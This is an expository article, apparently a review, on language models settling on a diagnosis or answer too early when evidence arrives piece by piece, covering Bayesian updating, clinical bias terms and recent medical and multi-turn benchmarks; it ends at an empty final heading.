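# Premature commitment to a single hypothesis by language models during sequential evidence gathering

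## What it means to keep several hypotheses open

People now give language models many tasks in which the evidence comes a piece at a time, such as questioning a patient and reading test results as they come back, or running one check after another to find a fault in a computer system. A model can make the mistake of premature commitment, which is settling on one hypothesis before the evidence separates it from its serious rivals. Doctors know this mistake well from their own work, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from medicine.

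The neurologist Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes a 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. By far the most common causes of a new headache at that age are benign, such as migraine, but scans showed masses in his brain, and a tumour or an infection became the leading explanation. A biopsy then found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, which would account for all his recent symptoms. The doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better, but his scans kept getting worse. Four months after the first visit he came back disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

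Newman-Toker does not fault the doctors for adopting vasculitis, which was a reasonable working diagnosis. The problem was that they gradually stopped treating it as provisional, both in the notes and in their own minds, and nobody reconsidered it as scan after scan contradicted it. A tumour had been on the man's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions still being considered as explanations for a patient's findings, but had dropped off it. The doctors could have kept vasculitis as their leading diagnosis, and even treated it, while still giving the tumour enough probability for the next scan to make them reconsider it.

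### Bayes' rule in a small example

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for keeping several hypotheses open. Suppose there are three hypotheses, A, B and C, and exactly one is true. They could be three diseases, or three possible causes of a program crash. Before any test, A has a probability of 0.5, B of 0.3 and C of 0.2. These starting probabilities are called priors.

A test then produces finding 1. To use it, one needs to know how probable the finding would be under each hypothesis, say 0.6 if A were true, 0.4 if B were true and 0.3 if C were true. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods, and they are easily confused with the probability of each hypothesis given the finding, which is what one wants to know. Westover, Westover and Bianchi (2011), in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, illustrate the difference with invented figures for children who come to an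 emergency room with abdominal pain. Of the children with appendicitis, 56% have a fever, but only 36% of those with a fever have appendicitis, because just 11% of the group have appendicitis and 13% of the other children also have a fever.

Bayes' rule gets from the likelihoods to the answer:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total of these products, P(E), so that the posteriors add up to one. For finding 1, the products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, which total 0.48. The posteriors are therefore 0.625 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C, which widens A's lead.

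A second test yields finding 2, which has a likelihood of 0.1 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.2 under C. The example assumes that these figures hold whether or not finding 1 is present. The old posteriors serve as the new priors, and multiplying them by the likelihoods gives 0.0625 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.025 for C, which total 0.2125. B overtakes A.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of finding 1 | Posterior after finding 1 | Likelihood of finding 2 | Posterior after finding 2 | Same, with finding 2 at half weight |
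|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a shorter form of the rule for comparing two rivals, and presents it as the most general version. The new ratio of their probabilities is the old ratio times the ratio of their likelihoods. After finding 1, A leads B by 2.5 to 1. Finding 2 is five times as probable under B as under A, so the ratio falls to 0.5 to 1. A finding changes the ratio only to the extent that the two hypotheses give it different probabilities. The man's improvement on steroids should therefore have counted for little. Steroids also relieve symptoms of brain tumours, by reducing the swelling around them, so the tumour hypothesis also predicted the improvement.

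The order of the findings does not affect the final probabilities. If finding 2 had come first, B would have led from the start with a probability of 0.625, and finding 1 would have lowered it to the same 0.59. An investigator whose final probabilities depend on which finding came first is not applying Bayes' rule.

### Three ways to miss B

Suppose that finding 2 is there to be found, and that an investigator (a doctor or a model) still ends up answering A.

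The investigator may have stopped after the first finding, when hypothesis A had a probability of 0.625, well ahead of any other. The arithmetic up to then was correct, so if the investigator made a mistake, it was stopping too early.

The investigator may also have seen finding 2 but given it too little weight. The natural measure of weight is the logarithm of the likelihood, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Giving finding 2 half its proper weight therefore means replacing each likelihood with its square root, so 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 become about 0.32, 0.71 and 0.45. The posteriors are then about 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B, so A keeps its lead. This error is hard to spot because the investigator did lower A in response to the finding, from 0.625 to 0.46, but by too little. With these numbers, A stays ahead at any weight below about 57% of the proper one.

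The investigator may also never have ordered the test. Finding 2 is then missing from the record, and the investigator's probabilities may be exactly right for the evidence at hand. Taking more turns would not help by itself, because the investigator could spend them all on tests whose results A, B and C predict equally well. *CaRT* (2025), a paper on teaching language models when to stop gathering information, makes the same distinction between deciding which question to ask and deciding when to stop asking.

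The final answer is A in all of these cases, so a score based only on final answers cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires knowing when the investigator answered, what probabilities it held along the way and which tests it chose. The cases also need different remedies. Forcing an investigator to wait for finding 2 helps one that would have stopped early, but does nothing for one that will discount the finding.

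### When stopping is reasonable

An early answer is not in itself an error. Someone who has to answer after finding 1 should say A, and will be right 62.5% of the time. The second test yields finding 2 with probability 0.2125, in which case the best guess switches to B, which is then right about 59% of the time. Otherwise, with probability 0.7875, the probability of A rises to about 0.71 and the best guess remains A. Averaged over both results, the best guess after the test is right 68.75% of the time.

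So the test raises accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars more than a right one, that gain is worth 62.50 dollars, and the investigator should pay no more than that for the test. The same reasoning applies if the test takes time or puts the patient at risk.

All of the gain comes from cases where the test changes the answer. On average, the test leaves the probability of A at 0.625. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the general point that waiting can improve the decision even though it does not raise the expected belief.

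In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that a free test never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it whenever there is some chance that the result will change what one does. Skyrms sets out the proof and the conditions it needs in *The Value of Knowledge*. One condition is that the test must not disturb the thing it measures. His counterexample is a film scene in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. Another condition is that the investigator must be certain of updating correctly on the result and then choosing the best act. The investigator who gives finding 2 half its weight fails this condition. That investigator will answer A whatever the second test shows, so the test adds nothing to accuracy and stopping after finding 1 loses nothing. I think timing and weighting are therefore less separate than they look, because there is no point in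 waiting for evidence that will be given too little weight to change the answer.

Medicine has long had its own version of the stopping rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. The MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* describes the lower threshold as the lowest probability of disease at which a positive result could raise that probability enough to justify treatment.

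*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, using a puzzle known as Pandora's box. One of several boxes holds a prize. At each step the model may check a box or commit to one, and every check multiplies the value of the prize by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Once the posterior probability for one box exceeds γ, the model should commit, because after another check it could collect at most γ times the prize's current value. If the boxes have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, the model should check again when γ is 0.9 and guess when γ is 0.6. The paper's everyday example is a bug in code, where the programmer can apply the most likely fix at once or first write a small test to check the suspected cause.

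A stricter standard leaves out the cost of tests. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reveal a medical case one observation at a time, with ten candidate diagnoses, and at each turn the model either answers or holds (waits for more evidence). They define the sufficiency boundary as the earliest turn at which the evidence so far rules out every candidate except the correct one. An answer before the boundary counts as premature even if it is right, and a hold at or after it counts as delay. The worked example never reaches this boundary, since A still has a probability of 0.29 after finding 2. The standard suits their set-up, where the next observation is free and the model only has to answer before the case runs out. Where tests cost something, answering before the boundary can be the best choice.

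### The clinical terms

Premature commitment is the broadest of the terms and applies to models as well as people. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests language models in medical consultations, uses "premature diagnostic commitment" in almost this sense. It applies the phrase to a model that ended a consultation after picking a plausible label that fitted one laboratory marker, and it lists the model's selective attention to confirming evidence as a separate fault.

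Premature closure is the clinical name for accepting a diagnosis too early and no longer considering alternatives. Many writers class it as a cognitive bias. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead regard it as a consequence of a physician's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, and they blame the information that created that confidence.

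Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or impression relative to what comes later. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) that at first looks like a heart attack. A clinician who has anchored on the heart attack cannot use the conflicting data that follow. Even an irrelevant anchor, such as an arbitrary number, can pull a person's estimate towards it.

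Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour the current hypothesis. In the worked example, it could lead an investigator to discount finding 2 or avoid the test that would reveal it. Confirmation bias and anchoring can lead a clinician to the same wrong diagnosis, and Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that researchers often confuse the two. On their account, anchoring affects how clinicians weigh the initial information, while confirmation bias affects how they search for and interpret evidence once a hypothesis is active. They suggest looking at the tests a clinician orders. If these could only support the favoured hypothesis, and none could rule out an alternative, that points to confirmation bias.

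These faults interact. To recover from anchoring on a first impression, a clinician has to gather evidence for and against it. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how premature closure can cut that process short and confirmation bias can skew it.

Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a label to gain acceptance as it passes from one person or record to the next, without new evidence. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* describes labels as becoming "stickier" once attached to a patient. Unlike the other faults, diagnostic momentum requires some kind of handover. In the vasculitis case, the pathologist's uncertainty was not properly conveyed to the treating team, and the team's own uncertainty was not carried into the follow-up. In Bayesian terms, the posterior rose without any new finding.

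### Models, agents and scaffolds

Some work on premature commitment concerns models that only read what someone shows them, and much of the rest concerns agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It takes an action, such as ordering a test or calling a software tool, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Ding and colleagues divide an agent's options into exploration actions, which gather information, and a commit action, which ends the episode with a final result.

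The model runs inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the program that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks. Some of what looks like the model's own decision may come from the scaffold. If the scaffold demands a diagnosis at every turn or caps the number of tests, it can make the model answer early when it would otherwise have kept gathering evidence. If it replaces the full record with a summary that omits the doubts, it can produce something close to diagnostic momentum.

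Many models also have a reasoning mode, or thinking mode, in which they write extended working before answering. While doing so, a model may correct a mistake in how it weighed the evidence or reconsider a hypothesis it had forgotten. The model still has to wait for finding 2 or request it, because extended working cannot supply that finding.

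## Answering before the evidence is in

An experimenter can study timing separately from the choice of tests by revealing a fixed sequence of evidence one piece at a time and letting the model decide only when to answer. Giving the same model the whole case at once and comparing the results helps distinguish errors caused by answering too early from those caused by lack of knowledge.

### Instructions split across messages

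Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions for six kinds of everyday chatbot task from existing benchmarks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic word problems, table captions and document summaries. They split each instruction into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. In one database task, the user first asks for large stores. Later messages explain that size means the number of products, that a large store has more than the average store, and that the user only wants the names.

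In most of the tasks, a second language model played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, picking whichever suited the conversation. The model under test was not told that more details were coming.

Splitting an instruction into shards can lose information, so Laban and colleagues checked for this. They ran each original instruction ten times, its shards ten times as a list in a single message, and the shuffled list ten times. They dropped any instruction for which either list scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand. In the main experiment, with 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the list's score was 95.1% of the original instruction's. When the same shards arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39% from the single-message level. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from the original instruction,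 86.5% from the list and 46% in conversation.

The scoring favoured conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted only its best attempt. A wrong early guess therefore did not itself lower the score. The drop in performance must have come from the effect of early guesses on later attempts, or from some other difficulty with conversations.

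Early guesses seem to persist. A model that writes a query as soon as the user mentions large stores has to guess what "large" means, perhaps floor area or sales. It should drop that guess once the user explains, but Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. In four tasks where they measured answer length, the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same instructions given in a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

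Laban and colleagues also sorted the Python and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. In the other tasks, models mostly tried right away. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth, and all 15 models scored higher with the later attempts. This suggests that answering early lowers scores but doesn't prove it, because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they attempted immediately may have differed from the ones where they asked a question first.

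A variant of the experiment gives better evidence. At the end of the conversation, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and listed every requirement again. With everything it needed in one message, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 59.1% without the reminder and 93.0% on the original instructions. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's failed attempts.

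Premature commitment does not explain the whole loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of these tasks with mostly newer models and scored only the last response. Across eight models, accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several. It fell to 51.0% when the user also asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing, and to 47.4% when the user instead proposed a change and then withdrew it. In about 60% of the errors that appeared only after a withdrawn proposal, the answer still contained the proposal. Those ideas came from the user rather than from a model's hasty answer, so models seem to have a more general difficulty discarding things mentioned earlier in a conversation.

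The size of the loss now depends a lot on the task and the model. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88% on Python functions, but from 94% to 42% on database queries. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that newer models lost 33% on average in a retest by Laban's team, compared with 39% for older models, and that some lost only 10% to 20% on Python. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studied models that look up documents before answering, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, which suggests that the models already had most of the ability they needed.

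### Medical cases one finding at a time

Unlike the models Laban tested, those in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had reason to expect more information. The benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 multiple-choice cases, mostly from medical exam questions and collections of dermatology cases. A language model split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, the main complaint, the physical examination and the laboratory results, and labelled each piece with one of 13 clinical categories. The average case has about nine turns. Fang and colleagues also made versions with exactly 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns.

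They checked for lost information much as Laban and colleagues had, by joining the pieces back together and comparing accuracy on the rejoined text with accuracy on the original. The difference averaged under 1% across the 11 models they tested.

In the question-first condition, the model sees the question and answer options at the start and is told to wait if the information is insufficient. After each new piece of information, it can wait, answer or change an earlier answer. In the question-last condition, the model receives the same pieces in the same order but sees the question only at the end, so it cannot answer early. The table gives results for the 600 cases from MedQA, the largest of the five sources. Med42-v2-70B is a model specialised for medicine.

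| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: initial answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: no answer by the end | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |

Fang and colleagues report, alongside their results for GPT-5-mini, that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Timing varied widely between models. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5. Med42-v2-70B answered at turn 1, and in 99.9% of all cases it picked an option after seeing only the question and the options, before any facts about the patient.

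Initial answers were less accurate than answers based on the whole case, by 19 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 48 for Med42-v2-70B. Withholding the question until the end removed nearly all of this gap for GPT-5-mini and most of it for Med42-v2-70B. So the models could use evidence that came in pieces, at least when they had not already answered. Fang and colleagues conclude that early answering is the main cause of the lost accuracy, though they present the question-last condition as a way to isolate the effect of timing, not as a realistic way to run a consultation.

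They also observe that models which waited longer had smaller gaps between the accuracy of their initial answers and their whole-case accuracy. Some of that is probably an artefact, because a model that answers only when the case is easy for it will look accurate whenever it does answer. The accuracy figures for the question-first condition must leave out cases without an answer, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy (93.2%) and its share of unanswered cases (21.7%) add up to more than 100%. Counting every case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with the right answer about 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini about 94%. MedGemma-27B, another medical model, waited longest in the nine-turn cases, but on MedQA it never answered half of the cases.

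### Corrections and new errors

Fang and colleagues compared how often models changed a wrong initial answer to a right final one with how often they did the reverse. For the commercial models, corrections were 10.6 times as common as new errors. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong answer in 20.0% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 1.7%, raising its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.8%.

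Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but the models were responding to new evidence, not finding mistakes by rereading their own work. Anyone who updates sensibly on new evidence will correct more errors than they introduce. In the worked example with hypotheses A, B and C, a perfect investigator who answers A after finding 1 will switch to B if finding 2 turns up. The switch corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.125 and replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability 0.0625, a ratio of 2 to 1. The ratio would be higher if finding 2 were more decisive. Exam cases usually contain enough evidence to single out one option by the end, so a high ratio partly reflects how the cases were written.

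The share of wrong initial answers that a model later corrected is more informative. On MedQA, this works out to about 85% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Med42-v2-70B and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude answered later, so it had less new evidence to come, and the cases it still got wrong may have been the hardest. Its low figure therefore does not necessarily show a tendency to stick to its first answer. Some small models did worse as evidence accumulated. Qwen2.5-3B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and its accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.8%.

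### Laboratory results

Fang and colleagues suspected that some kinds of evidence make a model more likely to answer. They tested this on the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory findings, fixing the length at ten turns and moving the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10 without changing the content.

GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn the results appeared in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, but in only 13.9% when it was turn 5 and 8.3% when it was turn 10. At turn 2, the rate was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests and 45.5% for others. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, with 25 in the first group and 11 in the second.

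The contrast between early and late results also overstates how much laboratory evidence prompts the model to answer. GPT-5-mini usually answers within the first few turns anyway, so by turn 10 few cases remain in which it could give a first answer. A fairer comparison would be how often it answers at turn 2 when some other finding appears there. Still, 75% is a high rate for a model that has seen one piece of a case and been told to wait, and the difference between the two disease groups suggests that the content of the results matters.

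It is much less clear whether the early results made the answers worse. GPT-5-mini's initial answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with middle ones and 77.1% with late ones. When the results came late instead of early, its initial accuracy rose from 55% to 91% in dermatology and fell from 65% to 48% in obstetrics and gynaecology, but these groups are small. Fang and colleagues say that saving salient evidence for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number matches the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's initial accuracy when the question came first (69.1%) and its accuracy when the question came last (92.4%), with late laboratory results in both conditions. If that is its source, it measures the effect of withholding the question rather than of moving the results.

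### When an early answer does harm

An early answer in MINT is harmful mainly if someone acts on it or if it ends the inquiry. Answering early barely affected GPT-5-mini's final accuracy, which was 94.8% in the question-first condition and 95.0% in the question-last condition. But a doctor who acted on the model's initial answer, or a program that stopped the consultation as soon as the model named a disease, would have been wrong 23.5% of the time instead of 5.2%.

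Med42-v2-70B is an exception, since its final accuracy was about 11 points lower when it had answered early than when it saw the question last. Laban's conversations are another, because the models there could also revise their answers but mostly did not recover. The form of the answer may explain much of the difference. Switching options on a multiple-choice question is easy and replaces the old answer completely. A database query or a program can contain several assumptions, and a model editing it has to find and remove each one.

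MINT also does not mark when the evidence in a case becomes sufficient, so its results do not separate premature answers from reasonable early ones.

### Psychiatric notes with a marked stopping point

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) supply such a marker in *Ask Before You Diagnose* and also make the first diagnosis final. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has up to five sections in a fixed order: the symptoms at admission, the psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's examination, and other relevant diagnoses.

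Two psychiatrists read each full note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, the earliest section by which there was enough information to make one. They agreed on whether the note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases and, where both thought it was, on the earliest section in 94.1%. A third psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and diagnosis. When the first two disagreed on the section, Presacan and colleagues used the earlier one. This cutoff resembles the sufficiency boundary of Feng and colleagues, but it depends on clinical judgement and does not require the evidence to rule out every other diagnosis.

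The model reads the first section and responds freely. A separate language model then classifies the response as a diagnosis, a request for more information or a refusal to diagnose. After a request for more information, the model gets the next section, while a diagnosis ends the run. A diagnosis counts as premature if it comes before the psychiatrists' section, on time if it comes at that section and late if it comes after.

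The psychiatrists chose the section after reading the whole note, so hindsight may have made the early sections look more conclusive than they would have at the time. Presacan and colleagues therefore consider the standard lenient. A diagnosis it marks as premature would probably still be premature under a stricter standard.

When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, the great majority of the nine models' diagnoses were premature. In cases where the psychiatrists wanted more than the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Small 3.1 asked for more information over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time. The prompt partly explains the premature diagnoses. It mentioned that more information might become available, but it also told the model to provide a diagnosis with its code, and a model that followed this instruction literally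 would answer at once. People who type in their symptoms and ask what is wrong are making much the same request.

As one would expect, Presacan and colleagues found that on-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones, whether scored by exact diagnostic code, wider category or broad group of disorders. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two sets contain different cases. If the first section of a note is sufficient for a diagnosis, no diagnosis of that patient can be premature, and such patients are probably easier to diagnose.

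Comparing full notes with notes in sequence largely avoids this problem because it starts from the same patients. Accuracy fell clearly when the notes came in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with full notes but lost the most accuracy in sequence, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less. In MINT, GPT-5-mini recovered from its early answers by reading on. A model that diagnosed early in Safe-Psych could not recover because it never saw the remaining sections.

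### Permission to abstain

Presacan and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to ask for the specific information it lacked. At the last section of the notes, it could abstain. Premature diagnoses fell substantially and timely ones rose, but in many cases the models never gave a diagnosis. Accuracy improved only a little and stayed lower than when the models were given the full notes.

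The reason is clearest when the model has the full note and may abstain, because timing then plays no part. The model only has to distinguish notes that support a diagnosis from notes that do not. Presacan and colleagues ran four models five times each in this condition. The table restates their averages as the share of each kind of note on which the model did or did not abstain.

| Model | Did not abstain, sufficient notes | Diagnosed, insufficient notes | Difference |
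|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.5% | 70.1% | 15.4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 41.7% | 24.0% | 17.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.3% | 69.0% | 10.3 points |
| Med42-v2-8B | 95.2% | 91.6% | 3.6 points |

Mistral Small 3.1 was far more cautious than GPT-5.4 but hardly better at distinguishing notes that supported a diagnosis from notes that did not. It avoided many unsupported diagnoses, but it also withheld most of the supported ones. A prompt that makes a model more cautious can likewise reduce both kinds of diagnosis without improving the model's judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient.

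Extended reasoning did not fix this in the one model Presacan and colleagues tested for it. Given the notes in sequence and allowed to abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2% of the cases with too little evidence for a diagnosis when it used no reasoning, 18.9% with a small reasoning budget and 23.2% with a budget 16 times larger. Even with the largest budget, it abstained on 71.4% of the cases that had enough evidence. Only about 9% of the cases, or roughly 95 patients, had too little evidence, so the apparent gain from the small budget amounts to about five patients.

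## Knowing the diagnosis and submitting at the wrong time

A model that diagnoses too early may be overconfident, or it may be uncertain and answer anyway. Its responses alone do not show which. MedEVM, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore records at every turn both the probability the model gives to each possible diagnosis and whether it submits a final one. EVM stands for "evidence-value misalignment", their name for a mismatch between the decision to answer and the evidence available.

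### Cases with a marked boundary

MedEVM has 1,050 cases drawn from published case reports. The model first sees ten candidate diagnoses and then gets one item of evidence per turn, such as a symptom or a scan finding, in the order of the original report. The average case has 25.6 items. After each item, the model either waits or submits one of the candidates. If it never submits one, the case counts as unanswered.

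GPT-5.4 chose the nine wrong candidates. Each had to share at least three symptoms or signs with the true diagnosis, and the report had to contain a finding that ruled it out. Feng and colleagues also dropped questions that strong models could answer from superficial cues, to make the diagnosis hard to guess early.

In symbols, the sufficiency boundary is:

t* = min { t : items 1 to t rule out every candidate except the correct one }

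A model's submission at turn τ is premature if τ < t* and delayed if τ > t*. In one case, a man has gradual hearing loss, a retracted eardrum and thick brown fluid in the middle ear. The first eight items leave several diagnoses possible. The ninth, a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, rules out everything but a fungus ball, so t* is 9.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked the boundary. Feng and colleagues kept a case only if all three picked the same turn and Gemini 3.5 Flash then confirmed it three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% accurately annotated. When the reviewers placed the boundary themselves, their answers typically differed by about a turn.

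The filtering probably favours cases settled by one decisive test, because three models would agree exactly on those. The boundary falls on average at item 21.3, about five-sixths of the way through. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients. A doctor in an ordinary clinic who guessed a simple build-up of fluid from hearing loss and a retracted eardrum would be right far more often than a model making the same guess in MedEVM. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of when models answer than of how often their early answers would harm routine patients.

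### Reading the probabilities

Feng and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from their output probabilities instead of asking the models to report it. At each turn they copied the conversation and added to the copy the fixed opening of a reply that submits a diagnosis, stopping just before the candidate's letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so they could read off the probability of each of the ten letters and rescale them to add up to one. For example, if C has a probability of 0.24 and the ten letters total 0.60, C gets 0.40. They measured the model's readiness to submit similarly, by comparing the probabilities of "answer" and "wait" at an earlier point in the reply. They added nothing from the copy to the real conversation.

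The probe measures which diagnosis the model would pick if it had to submit now. This is a reasonable proxy for the model's belief, but a model that is about to wait has not chosen a diagnosis.

The runs are also somewhat unstable. When Feng and colleagues reassigned the letters among the same ten diagnoses and changed nothing else, the final outcome (the diagnosis submitted or the failure to submit one) changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are a useful baseline for the other experiments.

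### When nine models submitted

The main experiments cover six of Alibaba's Qwen models, two Kimi models from Moonshot and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all with reasoning mode off. The table shows when the models submitted.

| Model | Premature | At the boundary | Delayed | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 17.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
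| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 42.7% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% |

Every model submitted at the boundary in fewer than half of the cases. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B did so about equally often, but in the remaining cases Kimi mostly gave no answer, while Qwen mostly submitted too early. As with the psychiatric notes, some of the difference between models looks like a difference in general caution, which reduces premature submissions but increases the opposite error. Larger models were not reliably better, since Qwen3-235B submitted prematurely more often than Qwen3-32B.

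Requiring a model to submit at the exact turn is a strict standard. If a submission within two turns of the boundary counts as on time, Qwen3.8-27B's premature share falls from 36.6% to 21.0%, though Qwen3-8B's only falls to 96.0%. A small tendency to answer early also adds up over a long case. If a model had a 5% chance of answering at each of about 20 turns before the boundary, it would answer prematurely in 64% of cases.

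Most problems in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are built from explicit rules, so logic, rather than models' judgment, determines when the known facts leave only one possible answer. Models still often answered before that point, although in this study they also had to choose what to ask. *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a benchmark based on traditional Chinese medicine, reveals evidence in stages. When the evidence was still insufficient, models became more likely to commit to an answer as more of it arrived, doing so in 1.2% to 13.7% of cases at the first stage and 45.4% to 81.2% at the second.

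### What the models believed at the boundary

When a run reached the boundary, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted late or not at all in 48% of cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often fail to submit on time even when they give the correct diagnosis a high probability.

That is probably true, but the averages don't show how often it happens. The models were prompted to answer once the evidence had ruled out all the other candidates. A model that gives the leading diagnosis a probability of 0.75 still has some reason to wait, particularly when seeing the next item carries no penalty. A model clearly fails when it is nearly certain and waits anyway, but an average of 0.75 could come from many such cases or from few.

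The evidence about premature answers is stronger. Feng and colleagues showed each model the cases it had answered too early and wrongly, this time in a new conversation with the evidence up to the boundary and without its earlier answer. The correct diagnosis ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases. Across all the premature cases, the boundary item alone raised the correct diagnosis's average probability by 0.25 to 0.33. So in many cases the model could interpret the decisive finding but had answered before seeing it. In the rest, seeing that finding would not have been enough for the model to rank the correct diagnosis first.

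### The same evidence in a different order

By Bayes' rule, the order of the findings should not affect the final probabilities. Feng and colleagues shuffled the items before the boundary in up to four ways per case, leaving the boundary item and everything after it in place. The outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

This order effect is less serious than it looks, because a model that stops early has seen different evidence in each order. In the worked example with hypotheses A, B and C, an investigator who always answers after one finding will say A if finding 1 comes first and B if finding 2 does, even with correct arithmetic both times. The order matters in that example only because the investigator stops too soon.

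A fairer test uses only the pairs of runs in which both orders reached the boundary, since the model had then seen the same items. The probabilities at that point were nearly the same in both orders, but the outcomes still differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases for eight of the models (Qwen3-8B reached the boundary too rarely to measure this). Some of that difference is probably the general instability that also appeared when only the letters changed. Still, two runs with the same evidence and almost the same probabilities can end differently, so the decision to submit depends on something besides the probabilities.

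### Misleading evidence

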